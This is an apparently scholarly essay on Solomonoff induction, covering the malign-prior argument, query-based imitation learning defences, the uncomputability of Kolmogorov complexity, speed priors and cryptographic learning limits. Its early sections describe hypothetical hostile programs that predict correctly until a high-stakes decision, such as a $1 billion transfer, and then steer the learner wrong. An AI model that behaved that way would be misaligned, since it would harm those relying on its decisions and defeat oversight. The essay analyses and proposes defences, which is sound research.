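Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, accept that the hypothesis is coherent but deny that it would get much weight. The beings don't know which user is running their program, so they have to choose at random from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. A program with no beings in it could sample from that distribution directly, and Cohen and Hutter claim that this program would be much simpler. They add that the beings gain nothing from the difficulty of specifying the keyboard, because the beings also have to pick the right location, and their chance of picking it is correspondingly low.

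Cole Wyeth, who had long been sceptical of Christiano's argument, reaches a less definite answer in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He calls the user's universe Predictoria and the interfering one Adversaria. His post quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both universes have the same laws of physics:

| Part of the program | Honest program | Hostile program |
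|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | shared laws | shared laws |
| Starting conditions | Predictoria's | Adversaria's |
| Location of the data | the user's planet | one simulation inside Adversaria |

Adversaria's civilisation and computers develop from its starting conditions, so they add nothing to the hostile program's length, and the two programs could be about equally long. Simulating the user a trillion times wouldn't give the hostile program a trillion times the weight, according to a comment under the post. Picking out one of those simulations takes about 40 bits, so each would get about a trillionth of the program's weight.

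Wyeth thinks the hostile program may need fewer bits to specify where the data come from, because Adversaria's inhabitants would simulate only places where someone makes decisions. The honest program has to specify that the data come from, say, a sensor on a robot and not from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. Wyeth can't tell whether this difference would save at least as many bits as it takes to describe Adversaria.

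Cohen and Hutter's direct program would make the same saving, but it would need its own definition of an important and exploitable world. The dispute is therefore about whether that definition is shorter than a program for a universe whose inhabitants would work it out themselves. Nobody has written either program. Cohen and Hutter point out that the inhabitants would have to be willing to try the scheme even though it would use a lot of resources and probably fail, and they couldn't check whether it had worked. This is a good reason to doubt that most intelligent beings would try it, but Xu's argument requires only one simple universe where they do.

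The beings might also want different things, so that their influences cancel out. Xu replies that the simplest universe could have most of the weight. Even 100 equally influential civilisations could each choose to act with 1% probability, which would give each a hundredth of the gains on average.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, questions whether the beings could know what to write. They live inside a computable program, so they can't compute M or exactly simulate anyone using it. They could study users of a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is slow. If the substitute also ran the beings' own program, simulating its user would require them to simulate themselves at reduced speed, so the moment when the user reads their output would already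 be in their past when the simulation reached it.

A reply under the post compares the beings to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals will earn its trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. nostalgebraist answers that a small error in an approximation can sometimes change the whole outcome, especially when a system refers to itself. This objection weakens the case for precise manipulation, but the beings may not need much precision if the user's important decisions are easy to guess.

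### Should a careful reasoner be suspicious too?

Wyeth used to think that M would not be making a mistake even if the argument's premises were true. If the evidence really favours the hypothesis that a civilisation is simulating us and may interfere, then M is right to give it weight, and we should take it seriously too. Cohen and Hutter use the same comparison between M and us to argue against the premises. If the hostile explanation were the simplest one for a predictor's data, it would also be the simplest one for our own lifetime of observations, and they think we shouldn't believe that.

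Wyeth changed his mind because M's prior doesn't favour worlds in which a computer is doing the predicting, even though anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it. A program therefore has to use bits to specify that the observations come from a robot's sensor, as if that were a strange coincidence, and Adversaria can explain it in few bits. Wyeth compares this reasoning to arguing that because you were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, a thinking being must have created the universe with you in mind.

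He qualifies the argument by noting that M is uncomputable, so no robot in our universe could run it, and a prior that gives little weight to a robot running M isn't entirely wrong. The argument may or may not apply to the approximation a real robot would use.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thinks the problem is broader than M. In a review under Xu's post, she argues that the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power to work out what simulators might want, and hypotheses about the learner's own observations, as if the learner were watching the world from outside. The suspicion also depends on who holds it, because an AI system that makes momentous decisions is a likely target for simulators and a milkmaid isn't. The two could therefore reason equally well and reach different conclusions.

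In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI meant to remove the outside viewpoint. AIXI is an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior over environments. They compare the original to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. In their variant, M predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. If an adversary picks the actions, normalisation makes the same difference as when an adversary picks a classifier's inputs. This result is about learning and doesn't show how much weight hostile programs would have.

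In a comment on Xu's post, Christiano says he suspects that the same problem would remain if Solomonoff induction were replaced with a reflective oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues use.

### What Wyeth still doubts

Wyeth now concedes that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", but he thinks it works only if Adversaria meets demanding conditions. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without being written into the program. If the program had to define intelligence explicitly, it could use that definition to point to the real user instead. Life probably also has to appear early, because specifying a very late time could take too many bits.

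The inhabitants must then care a great deal about other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They must also have enough computing power for the simulations, and they may have to coordinate with rival civilisations that they can't fully simulate. The user's universe must be computable too, and the user must be able to reason about Adversaria.

The hostile hypothesis also loses weight over time. Each important moment that passes without anything strange happening is evidence against it, and moments with short descriptions become rarer as the record grows. A user should therefore eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere, but this could take many years, and the suspicion could return around important moments. Wyeth guesses that M probably isn't malign in practice.

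Christiano also thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. In his view, it arises when a learner is much weaker than the agents inside its own prior, which is worth avoiding for other reasons too.

### What a hostile hypothesis could do to a classifier

Suppose the true labelling rule takes 60 bits and a hostile program takes 50. The hostile program is d = 10 bits shorter, so it starts with 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight. Both programs predict the correct labels until the input that the beings were waiting for arrives, so the ratio stays the same until then. On that input, a learner with only these two hypotheses gives the wrong label a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. The true label then eliminates the hostile program.

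The learner has made one mistake, and would still make only one if the hostile program started 100 bits ahead. With many hostile programs, it still makes at most 60 mistakes on a 60-bit rule.

But the limit doesn't account for the cost of each mistake. If the classifier screens bank transfers and an ordinary mistake costs $100, 60 mistakes cost $6,000. Wrongly approving one fraudulent $1 billion transfer would cost more than 160,000 times as much. A program that goes wrong by accident would probably do so on an ordinary transfer, but the beings would wait for the $1 billion one.

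John Wentworth, in another review of Xu's post, objects that enough data removes the problem, because M eventually predicts as well as any computable method. Christiano replies that the beings could save their wrong answers for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. A classifier that learns from a single batch gets no feedback on any new input.

A very simple rule is fairly safe from hostile programs. The smallest universe in Xu's range takes 80 bits to describe, so a hostile program would be at least 60 bits longer than a 20-bit rule and have less than a billionth of a billionth of the rule's prior weight. The argument is stronger when the labels depend on something that takes many bits to describe, such as one person's judgement.

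### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

A learner could avoid the serious mistake by asking for the true answer whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops this idea for a learner that imitates a human demonstrator. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) presents the idea as a way to limit what programs with their own goals could achieve.

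The learner ranks its hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The probability that the learner takes a given action is the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

For example, suppose one kept hypothesis gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. The lowest probabilities are 0.6 for label 1 and 0.1 for label 0, so the learner asks with the remaining probability, 0.3. If one hypothesis is certain of 1 and the other is certain of 0, both lowest probabilities are zero and the learner always asks. A hostile program therefore can't force a label that the true hypothesis rules out, as long as the learner has kept the true hypothesis. A conflicting prediction from the program only makes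 the learner ask, and the answer is then evidence against the program.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner keeps the true hypothesis at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that hypothesis's starting weight. If α is a thousandth of w, this probability is at least 99.9%. When a fixed rule determines every label without error, the true rule's weight never falls below w, so with any α up to w, the learner always keeps that rule and never outputs a wrong label.

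The price is the number of questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³.

The learner therefore asks less and less often, but the bound is about 5 × 10^22 for two labels, a 10-bit true hypothesis and α = w/1,000. If α stays at the same fraction of w, each extra bit in the true hypothesis multiplies the bound by about 16. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

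In their toy example, the learner asked far fewer questions than the theorem's bound, which would be about 2 × 10^50 for this case if all the hypotheses started with equal weight. The learner stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and it had about half a million hypotheses about her choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. About three-eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations. But the example contained no hypotheses that predict correctly for a while in order to go wrong later.

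Christiano describes a much harder case in a comment under Cohen's post. There are N equally likely hypotheses, and on each decision exactly one disagrees with the rest. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the true one, and following the others would cause a catastrophe. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time, and most answers eliminate only one hypothesis. With about a million hypotheses, it may need about a million questions. An ordinary weighted vote would make at most 20 mistakes, but one of them could be the catastrophe.

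Cohen replies that this case is unrealistic, because real data would quickly refute a large share of the wrong hypotheses at once. The paper suggests asking many questions at the start for this reason. Those questions would remove ordinary wrong hypotheses, but capable hostile ones would answer them correctly.

Another comment under Cohen's post sketches a cheaper method for two labels and hypotheses that make definite predictions. It assumes that we know a lower limit δ on the true rule's weight and an upper limit ε on the combined weight of all hostile hypotheses. The learner discards every hypothesis lighter than δ. It outputs a label only if the weight behind that label exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other label. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly

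log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If the true rule has weight 2^(−20) and the hostile hypotheses have a combined weight of 2^(−15), the number of questions is about 47. If the true rule has weight 2^(−40) and the hostile ones have 2^(−10), it is about a billion. Christiano accepts the method for definite predictions, but he gives significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more. The number of questions would then be impossibly large, and the extra computation needed to run so many hypotheses could be too. Both therefore depend on how much more prior weight the hostile programs have than the true rule, which Xu, Wyeth, and Cohen and Hutter disagree about.

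Both methods also assume that the true hypothesis is in the learner's pool and that asking is safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. Asking can come too late to be safe, as when a driver has to take over a second before a crash. The later paper *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies similar caution to agents that learn from rewards, and proposes replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

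## What does the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity rule out?

The prior weight of any rule, benign or adversarial, depends on the length of its shortest program, and no algorithm can compute this length for every rule. This limits what anyone can prove about simplicity and how closely a real learner can approximate M.

### From Berry's paradox to a proof

The proof comes from Berry's paradox. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives a version that counts syllables. English has a finite number of syllables, so phrases of 20 syllables or fewer can describe only finitely many numbers. There must be a "smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". But that phrase, with "the" in front, describes the number in only 19 syllables.

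The paradox relies on a loose meaning of "describe". If a description has to be a program that outputs the number, the contradiction becomes a proof that no program can compute K.

Suppose a program could calculate K(x) for every string x. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, calculates the complexity of each, and outputs the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs shorter than that. If the program for K and the search routine together take 10,000 bits, and the number one million takes another 39 in a simple self-delimiting code, the whole program is 10,039 bits long. But it outputs a string that no program shorter than a million bits can output, which is impossible. A longer program for K would lead to the same contradiction, because we could search for a higher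 complexity, and making the number ten times as large adds only about seven bits.

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, proves that an algorithm that may run forever on some strings, but is right whenever it answers, can give K for only finitely many strings. If it answered for infinitely many, we could run the same search on just those strings. Vitányi uses plain complexity, where programs don't have to mark their own ends, but the argument also works for K.

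Knowing a string can be almost no help in finding its complexity. The complexity of an n-bit string is a number no larger than about n, so it takes at most about log₂ n bits to write down. Bauwens and Shen proved, according to Vitányi, that at every length there are strings whose complexity takes about that many bits to specify even when the string is given. For a string of a million bits, this is about 20 bits.

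### What nobody can prove

In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, used a similar argument to find a limit on mathematical proof. For any system of axioms that proves only true statements, a program can search through all the proofs until it finds one showing that a particular string has a complexity greater than the program's own length, and then output that string. But a string's complexity can't be greater than the length of a program that outputs it, so the system contains no such proof. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) distinguishes this argument from Berry's paradox because the program would output the first string in the order of the proofs, not the smallest string.

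If the axioms take N bits to describe and the search routine takes c bits, the axioms can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above N + c bits. *The Limits of Mathematics* (Chaitin, 1994) gives c as 735 bits for a version of the programming language LISP. For axioms that take 5,000 bits to describe in this language, the limit is 5,735 bits, and nearly all long strings exceed it. For example, a sequence of a million coin flips has a complexity of at least 999,990 bits with a probability above 99.9%, because there are too few shorter programs to produce most of the possible sequences.

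Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program has the same output. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, he shows that an N-bit theory can't prove that any program longer than N + c bits is elegant. So although we can show that a classification rule is simple by writing a short program for it, we generally can't prove that a longer program is the shortest one for its rule.

The argument over hostile programs has the same imbalance. Writing a short hostile program would show that one exists, but it's much harder to show that none exists below a given length. Xu's estimate of 128 bits is probably too small for Chaitin's limit to rule out such a proof, but the proof would have to cover every program up to that length, of which there could be about 10^38, including those that never stop.

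The mistake bounds for classification don't require knowing a rule's exact Kolmogorov complexity. If somebody writes a 60-bit program for a rule, the weighted vote over all computable rules makes at most 60 mistakes on it, whether or not a shorter program exists.

### Upper bounds with no sign of when to stop

We can approximate K(x) from above. A program can contain the string x, so K(x) is at most the length of x plus a little overhead. Vitányi's procedure starts with this upper bound as its estimate and runs every program up to that length in parallel, one step at a time. Whenever a program shorter than the current estimate outputs x and halts, its length becomes the new estimate. The shortest program for x halts after some finite time, so the estimate eventually reaches K(x) and stays there.

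But we can't tell when this has happened. Suppose the shortest program found so far takes 5,000 bits, and a 400-bit program is still running. That program may eventually output x, or it may run forever. If we had a test for whether the estimate had reached K(x), we could run the procedure until the test succeeded, and K would be computable. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes the procedure as reaching its limit at a finite step that we can't bound.

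We also cannot choose a waiting time that works for every string. However long we wait, and whatever error we accept, the estimate will still be too high by more than that error for infinitely many strings.

No algorithm can approximate K from below in the same way. If one could produce rising lower bounds that converged to K(x), we could run it alongside Vitányi's procedure until the two estimates met at the exact value.

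### A million digits of π

A program of about 300 characters can calculate the first million binary digits of π, so their complexity is at most about 2,400 bits. But an ordinary compression program looks for repeated passages and for symbols that occur more often than others. The digits of π have neither to any useful extent, so the compressed file is still about a million bits long, which overestimates their complexity by a factor of more than 400.

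Running all programs in parallel would eventually find the short one, but there are 2^2400 strings of that length to try, a number with more than 700 digits.

An adversary could use these digits, in order, as the labels for successive inputs. The weighted vote over all computable rules would make at most about 2,400 mistakes. A learner that relied on an ordinary compressor would be wrong about half the time for as long as the labels continued. The adversary wouldn't have to run the learner's program or react to its predictions.

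Vitányi's work on clustering files by compression assumes that natural data contain no complicated mathematical constructs like π. If so, a good compressor finds most of the regularities, and the compressed file isn't much longer than the shortest program that outputs the original. The assumption is reasonable for text or photographs that nobody has tampered with. But we can't check it for a particular file, and an adversary has no reason to supply data that satisfy it.

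### Which approximations hold up

Vitányi prefers methods that restrict the strings or accept something weaker than a single answer. Peter Bloem and colleagues assume that the data come from a model in a chosen class. A computable estimate can then be reliable in most cases, because the probability that it is wrong by more than k bits falls exponentially as k increases. Vitányi notes that they did not work out which concrete classes to use.

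Another algorithm lists candidate programs for x and always includes one whose length is within a constant number of bits of the shortest. The number of candidates grows with the square of the length of x, so a 1,000-bit string might need about a million, apart from a constant factor. The algorithm doesn't identify the right candidate, and we can't always find it by running them all, because some may never stop.

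Vitányi is much more critical of a popular method that Hector Zenil proposed, based on Levin's coding theorem. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal machine outputs x and halts when its program is a series of coin flips. The theorem states that

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1).

Zenil and his co-authors ran large numbers of very small Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, and counted how often each string appeared as output. They used this formula to convert the frequencies into complexities. Vitányi objects that their estimates are below about 20 bits, while the constant in the theorem is probably much larger than 100 bits. The error could therefore be several times larger than the quantity being measured. He concludes that the method is suggestive, but nobody can prove it correct in its current form.

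### Why M's predictions are harder than M

We can approximate M(x) from below, but to predict the next bit we have to compare M(x0) with M(x1). Both estimates only rise, but the prediction can move in either direction, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Stage | M(x0) so far | M(x1) so far | Normalised prediction of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.75 |
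| 3 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.60 |

A classifier that stopped at stage 2 would output the label 1, and one that stopped at stage 3 would output 0. The estimates converge to the true prediction, but a program that is still running could change the answer at any later stage.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, work out exactly how uncomputable each version of M is. They call a quantity limit-computable if an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to it, even if the estimates rise and fall before converging. Without a halting oracle, a computer can't approximate anything beyond this level, so they argue that a theoretical ideal should at least be limit-computable to be useful.

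| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| M | approximable from below | limit-computable |
| Normalised M | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| Measure mixture | not limit-computable on some machines | not limit-computable on some machines |
| Normalised measure mixture | not limit-computable on some machines | not limit-computable on some machines |

The measure mixture deals with M's missing probability by leaving out every program that prints only a finite string. This requires knowing which programs print forever, which is even harder than knowing which ones halt. Suppose a program prints a 0 each time it finds another pair of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. It prints forever only if there are infinitely many such pairs, and mathematicians don't know whether there are. However long we watch the program, we can't confirm that it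 will keep printing or that it has printed its last 0. Ordinary normalisation doesn't need this information, so it is much easier to approximate.

Sterkenburg proves that no algorithm can approximate M's predictions from below, that is, with estimates that only rise toward the true probabilities. The proof uses Putnam's adversary, who supplies 1s until the learner gives another 1 a probability above one half, and then supplies a 0. If such an algorithm existed, the adversary could supply the 0 as soon as an estimate passed one half, because M's true probability would be at least that high. The resulting sequence would be computable, so M's predictions would have to converge to the correct ones, but they would be wrong at every 0.

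M is limit-computable, but anyone who uses it has to stop the calculation at some point and act on the current estimate. As Sterkenburg points out, if an algorithm decides when to stop, the whole predictor is computable and so can't learn every computable sequence. If no algorithm can make that decision, a computer can't make the predictions.

### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the usual answers to two objections undermine each other. One objection is that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. The program for endless zeros might be shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones on one machine, but longer on another. After seeing ten zeros, the two versions of M could then make opposite predictions. Neth reports that Rathmanner and Hutter explored whether some machines are more natural than others, but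 reached no firm conclusion.

Defenders reply that the difference disappears with enough data. Any two versions of M dominate each other, up to a constant factor, so after normalisation they give probability zero to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem then shows that their greatest disagreement about any future event almost surely shrinks to zero.

The other objection is that M is uncomputable. Defenders point to computable approximations, but by Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may assign zero to different sequences, in which case the theorem no longer guarantees that they will agree.

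Neth illustrates such a blind spot with a predictor that always treats the data as fair coin flips, so it gives the infinite sequence of zeros a probability of zero. A second predictor starts by giving a probability of one half to that sequence and one half to coin flips. After ten zeros, the second predictor gives about a 99.95% probability to another zero, while the first still gives 50%. As more zeros arrive, the second predictor's probability that the zeros will continue forever approaches one, but the first's stays at zero. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever one predictor gives a positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

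We could make the approximations converge by accepting only those that rule out the same computable sequences. But M is supposed to avoid ruling out any computable sequence in advance. Defenders therefore cannot have a prior that is both usable and eventually independent of the machine.

A defender might say that M is still their real prior and that the approximations are only tools for calculating it. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it's unclear what would make M the agent's real prior.

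The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim that a practical version of M would be objective. But it shows only that approximations may disagree forever, not that they usually will. If one approximation includes another among its hypotheses, the regret bound limits how much worse the more inclusive one can do on any sequence. In the coin-flip example, the second predictor can lose at most one bit more than the first, and it does far better on a long run of zeros. The two predictors disagree permanently, but the data give us a good reason to choose between them.

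### Is M an ideal for machine learning?

In a 1997 passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Solomonoff wrote that his method could still be useful as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". We could limit computing time and raise the limit as computers improve, so that practical methods come closer to M. Philosophers defend ideals of rationality in a similar way, as standards that people can try to approach even though no one can meet them.

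Sterkenburg doubts that M is useful as such a standard. For any computable method, we can design a universal machine that runs only that method within the chosen time limit. The method then counts as an approximation to that machine's version of M, so almost any development in machine learning could count as progress towards the ideal. Researchers who want to approach M on purpose would first have to choose a machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. At every stage, their approximation would also lack M's main advantage, the ability to learn every computable sequence, because no computable method has it. Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible.

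Sterkenburg has similar doubts about using M to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Solomonoff, and later Rathmanner and Hutter, connect M's preference for short programs with the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. Suppose all strings of 100 bits are equally likely. A 10-bit program begins 2^90 of them and a 20-bit program begins only 2^80, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times the weight. The preference for simplicity then follows from treating all the strings alike. Sterkenburg objects, as before, that random sources other than fair coin flips produce the same mixtures.

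Even if we accept the coin flips, a practical learner can't compute K, so it has to use a computable measure of description length. But every way of assigning probabilities corresponds to a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, so every predictor assigns higher probability to what is simple in its own code. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't help us choose between codes.

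Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues. They chose a neural network's parameters at random and recorded which Boolean function it computed, that is, which rule for turning a row of bits into a single bit. The network produced simple functions much more often than complex ones, as judged by a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees little use in treating this preference for simplicity as a stand-in for a universal one. He would rather ask which kinds of data it suits.

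I think Sterkenburg is right that M can't tell us which code or machine to use.

Following his summary of the theory's advice increases both the regret bound and the computation needed, though. Going from 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses to a million adds only about ten bits to the bound, but running them all takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

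## What would a computable version cost?

A time limit makes Solomonoff induction computable. We choose a maximum program length and a maximum number of steps, then run every program up to that length on each input, stopping it at the step limit. Any program that gives a wrong label or runs out of time loses its vote. The halving argument still works, so the learner makes at most 60 mistakes on any rule computed by a 60-bit program that finishes in time.

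Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that Solomonoff suggested a time limit in his original paper. He suggested replacing K(x) with what researchers now call time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. K^t(x) is computable because an algorithm can try every program and stop each one after t steps, but the number of programs to run is enormous.

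### Running every program

Suppose a computer could run 10^18 program steps a second, roughly the number of arithmetic operations the fastest supercomputers perform. There are up to 2^60 self-delimiting programs of 60 bits or fewer, and that limit doubles with each extra bit.

| Maximum program length | Number of programs | Time at one step each | Time at a million steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 1 second | 13 days |
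| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years | 40 billion years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 trillion years | 10^19 years |

A program can do almost nothing in one step, so the estimates in the third column are far too optimistic. Faster computers help little, because a machine a thousand times as fast can search programs only ten bits longer in the same time. A tiny neural network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each takes 8,000 bits to write down. This search will never reach it unless it also has a far shorter description.

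### Levin search

The brute-force search gives every program the same time limit, and nobody knows in advance what that limit should be. In 1973 Levin found a way to avoid choosing one. His search works in phases. Phase i runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of length ℓ 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 30, for example, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps, a 20-bit program gets 1,024 and a 30-bit program gets one. The next phase doubles all of these times and adds the 31-bit programs.

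A program of ℓ bits that needs t steps finishes in the first phase i that is at least ℓ + log₂ t. Adding one bit to the program's length therefore delays it by one phase, as does doubling its running time. The search would find a 40-bit rule that takes 32 steps (phase 45) before a 30-bit rule that takes a million steps (phase 50).

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, count the steps. Each program length gets 2^i steps in phase i, so the phase takes i · 2^i steps, and the first k phases together take

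2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2.

A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 30. By the end of that phase, the search has taken about 62 billion steps, or 61 million times as many as the program needs on its own. A factor of 2^20, or about a million, comes from the program's length, and the remaining 58 from the number of phases. A more careful schedule can remove most of the factor of 58, but not the factor of 2^20.

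If an ℓ-bit program solves a type of problem quickly, and we can check its answers quickly, Levin search solves every problem of that type in about 2^ℓ times as long as the program takes, even if nobody knows what the program is. Theorists call the search optimal up to a constant factor, because 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem. But for a 100-bit program, the constant is about 10^30. The computer in the table would take about 9 billion years to find a 100-bit program that takes 1,024 steps.

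### Speed priors

Levin search finds one program, while Solomonoff induction averages over all of them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, combined the two ideas in 2002 in what he called the speed prior. Apart from a constant factor, it gives a string x the probability

Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sum is over the programs p that output x, |p| is the length of p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Filan and his co-authors proposed a variant that penalises length less heavily:

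Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

Doubling a program's running time halves its weight in both Schmidhuber's prior and the variant. An extra bit of length divides the weight by four in Schmidhuber's prior, and by two in the variant and in M. In the variant, strings that take more than a million steps to produce have a combined probability of at most one in a million.

A learner using these priors still learns simple patterns, as long as they are quick to compute. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, so it contributes 2^(−100)/n² to the variant. By the halving argument, a learner that always predicts the more probable bit under the variant makes at most 100 + 2 log₂ n mistakes. The limit is 140 mistakes in the first million bits and 180 in the first trillion. With M, the limit would stay at about 100, plus a constant, however long the sequence ran.

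For random data, Filan and colleagues compare the variant with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If an algorithm can estimate those probabilities in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the variant's extra loss after n steps is at most proportional to √(n log n). They couldn't prove this for Schmidhuber's prior and suspect it is false. A sequence of n coin tosses needs a program of about n bits, and the double penalty on length gives that program a weight of 2^(−2n) instead of 2^(−n). Their bound on the extra loss then grows in proportion to n, which makes it useless.

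Both priors are computable, but the algorithms that Filan and colleagues give for approximating them are slow:

| String to evaluate | Schmidhuber's speed prior | The variant |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | exponential time | doubly exponential time |
| A string from a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial time | exponential time |

Exponential time grows like 2^n, and doubly exponential time like 2 to the power 2^n. The algorithms run the phases of Levin search and add up the weights of the programs that output x. After k phases, they have missed at most 2^(−k) of the total weight in Schmidhuber's prior. The guarantee for the variant is only 2/(k + 1), because very many long, fast programs might together have a large share of the weight. Guaranteeing that the missed share is at most a thousandth takes 10 phases for Schmidhuber's prior, or about 18,000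 steps. It takes 1,999 phases for the variant, and the number of steps has more than 600 digits.

Better algorithms might exist, but none can approximate either prior in polynomial time on every string. The proof is Putnam's argument with a time limit. An adversary who contradicted a polynomial-time approximation at every step would produce a sequence that is also computable in polynomial time. The prior would make relatively few mistakes on this sequence, but the approximation would get every bit wrong.

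So a predictor that learns everything computable in polynomial time can't run in polynomial time, just as a predictor that learns everything computable can't be computable. One way to avoid this problem is to fix the limits beforehand. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk described a predictor that runs in polynomial time and learns every source within a chosen time limit and a small limit on program length, but it may never learn a source that takes slightly longer than the time limit.

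### Labels made with a secret key

Putnam's adversary has to run the learner, so a learner can defeat it by using more computing power than the adversary has. But an adversary that uses cryptography needs hardly any computing power and doesn't have to inspect the learner.

In cryptography, a pseudorandom function takes a key and an input and returns an output, which here is a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute the function almost instantly, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses without the key. The adversary chooses a 128-bit key at random, keeps it secret, and labels every input with the function.

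This rule is easy for Solomonoff induction because a program for the labels needs only the 128-bit key and the function's code, whose length doesn't depend on the key. The weighted vote over all computable rules therefore makes at most 128 mistakes plus a constant, whatever the inputs are. M has the same limit if it predicts only the labels and the inputs arrive in a simple order, such as 1, 2, 3, .... Each label also rules out about half of the remaining keys, so 140 labels would almost certainly leave only the right one.

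An efficient learner can do only slightly better than guessing. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) prove this in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* by turning any successful learner into a method for breaking the function.

Suppose an efficient learner can study labelled examples and then predict the label of a new input with noticeably better than even chances. Someone gives us a sealed box that contains either the pseudorandom function with an unknown key or a truly random function, which has an independent coin toss for every input. We can find out which by the following test:

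1. Choose some inputs at random, ask the box for their labels, and give these examples to the learner.
2. Choose a new input at random and have the learner predict its label.
3. Ask the box for the true label and see whether the learner was right.

If the box contains the random function, the learner has no information about the new label and is right half the time, unless the new input happens to be one of the training examples, which is extremely unlikely if there are enough possible inputs. If the box contains the pseudorandom function, the learner is right more often. A learner that is right 51% of the time would get about 51,000 of 100,000 new labels right, compared with about 50,000 for the random function. Chance typically moves the total by only about 160, so the test would show which function the box contains. By definition, no efficient algorithm can tell a pseudorandom function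 from a random one, so the learner can't exist.

The inputs in the proof are random, so the adversary doesn't have to pick difficult ones. Letting the learner choose its own inputs doesn't help, because the test could pass the learner's questions to the box. More examples don't help either unless the learner also has time to find the key.

Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

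The theorem is about what happens as keys get longer, and "efficient" means polynomial in the length of the key. For a particular function with a 128-bit key, we have to assume that no attack is much faster than trying every key. At 10^18 keys a second, that would take 11 trillion years.

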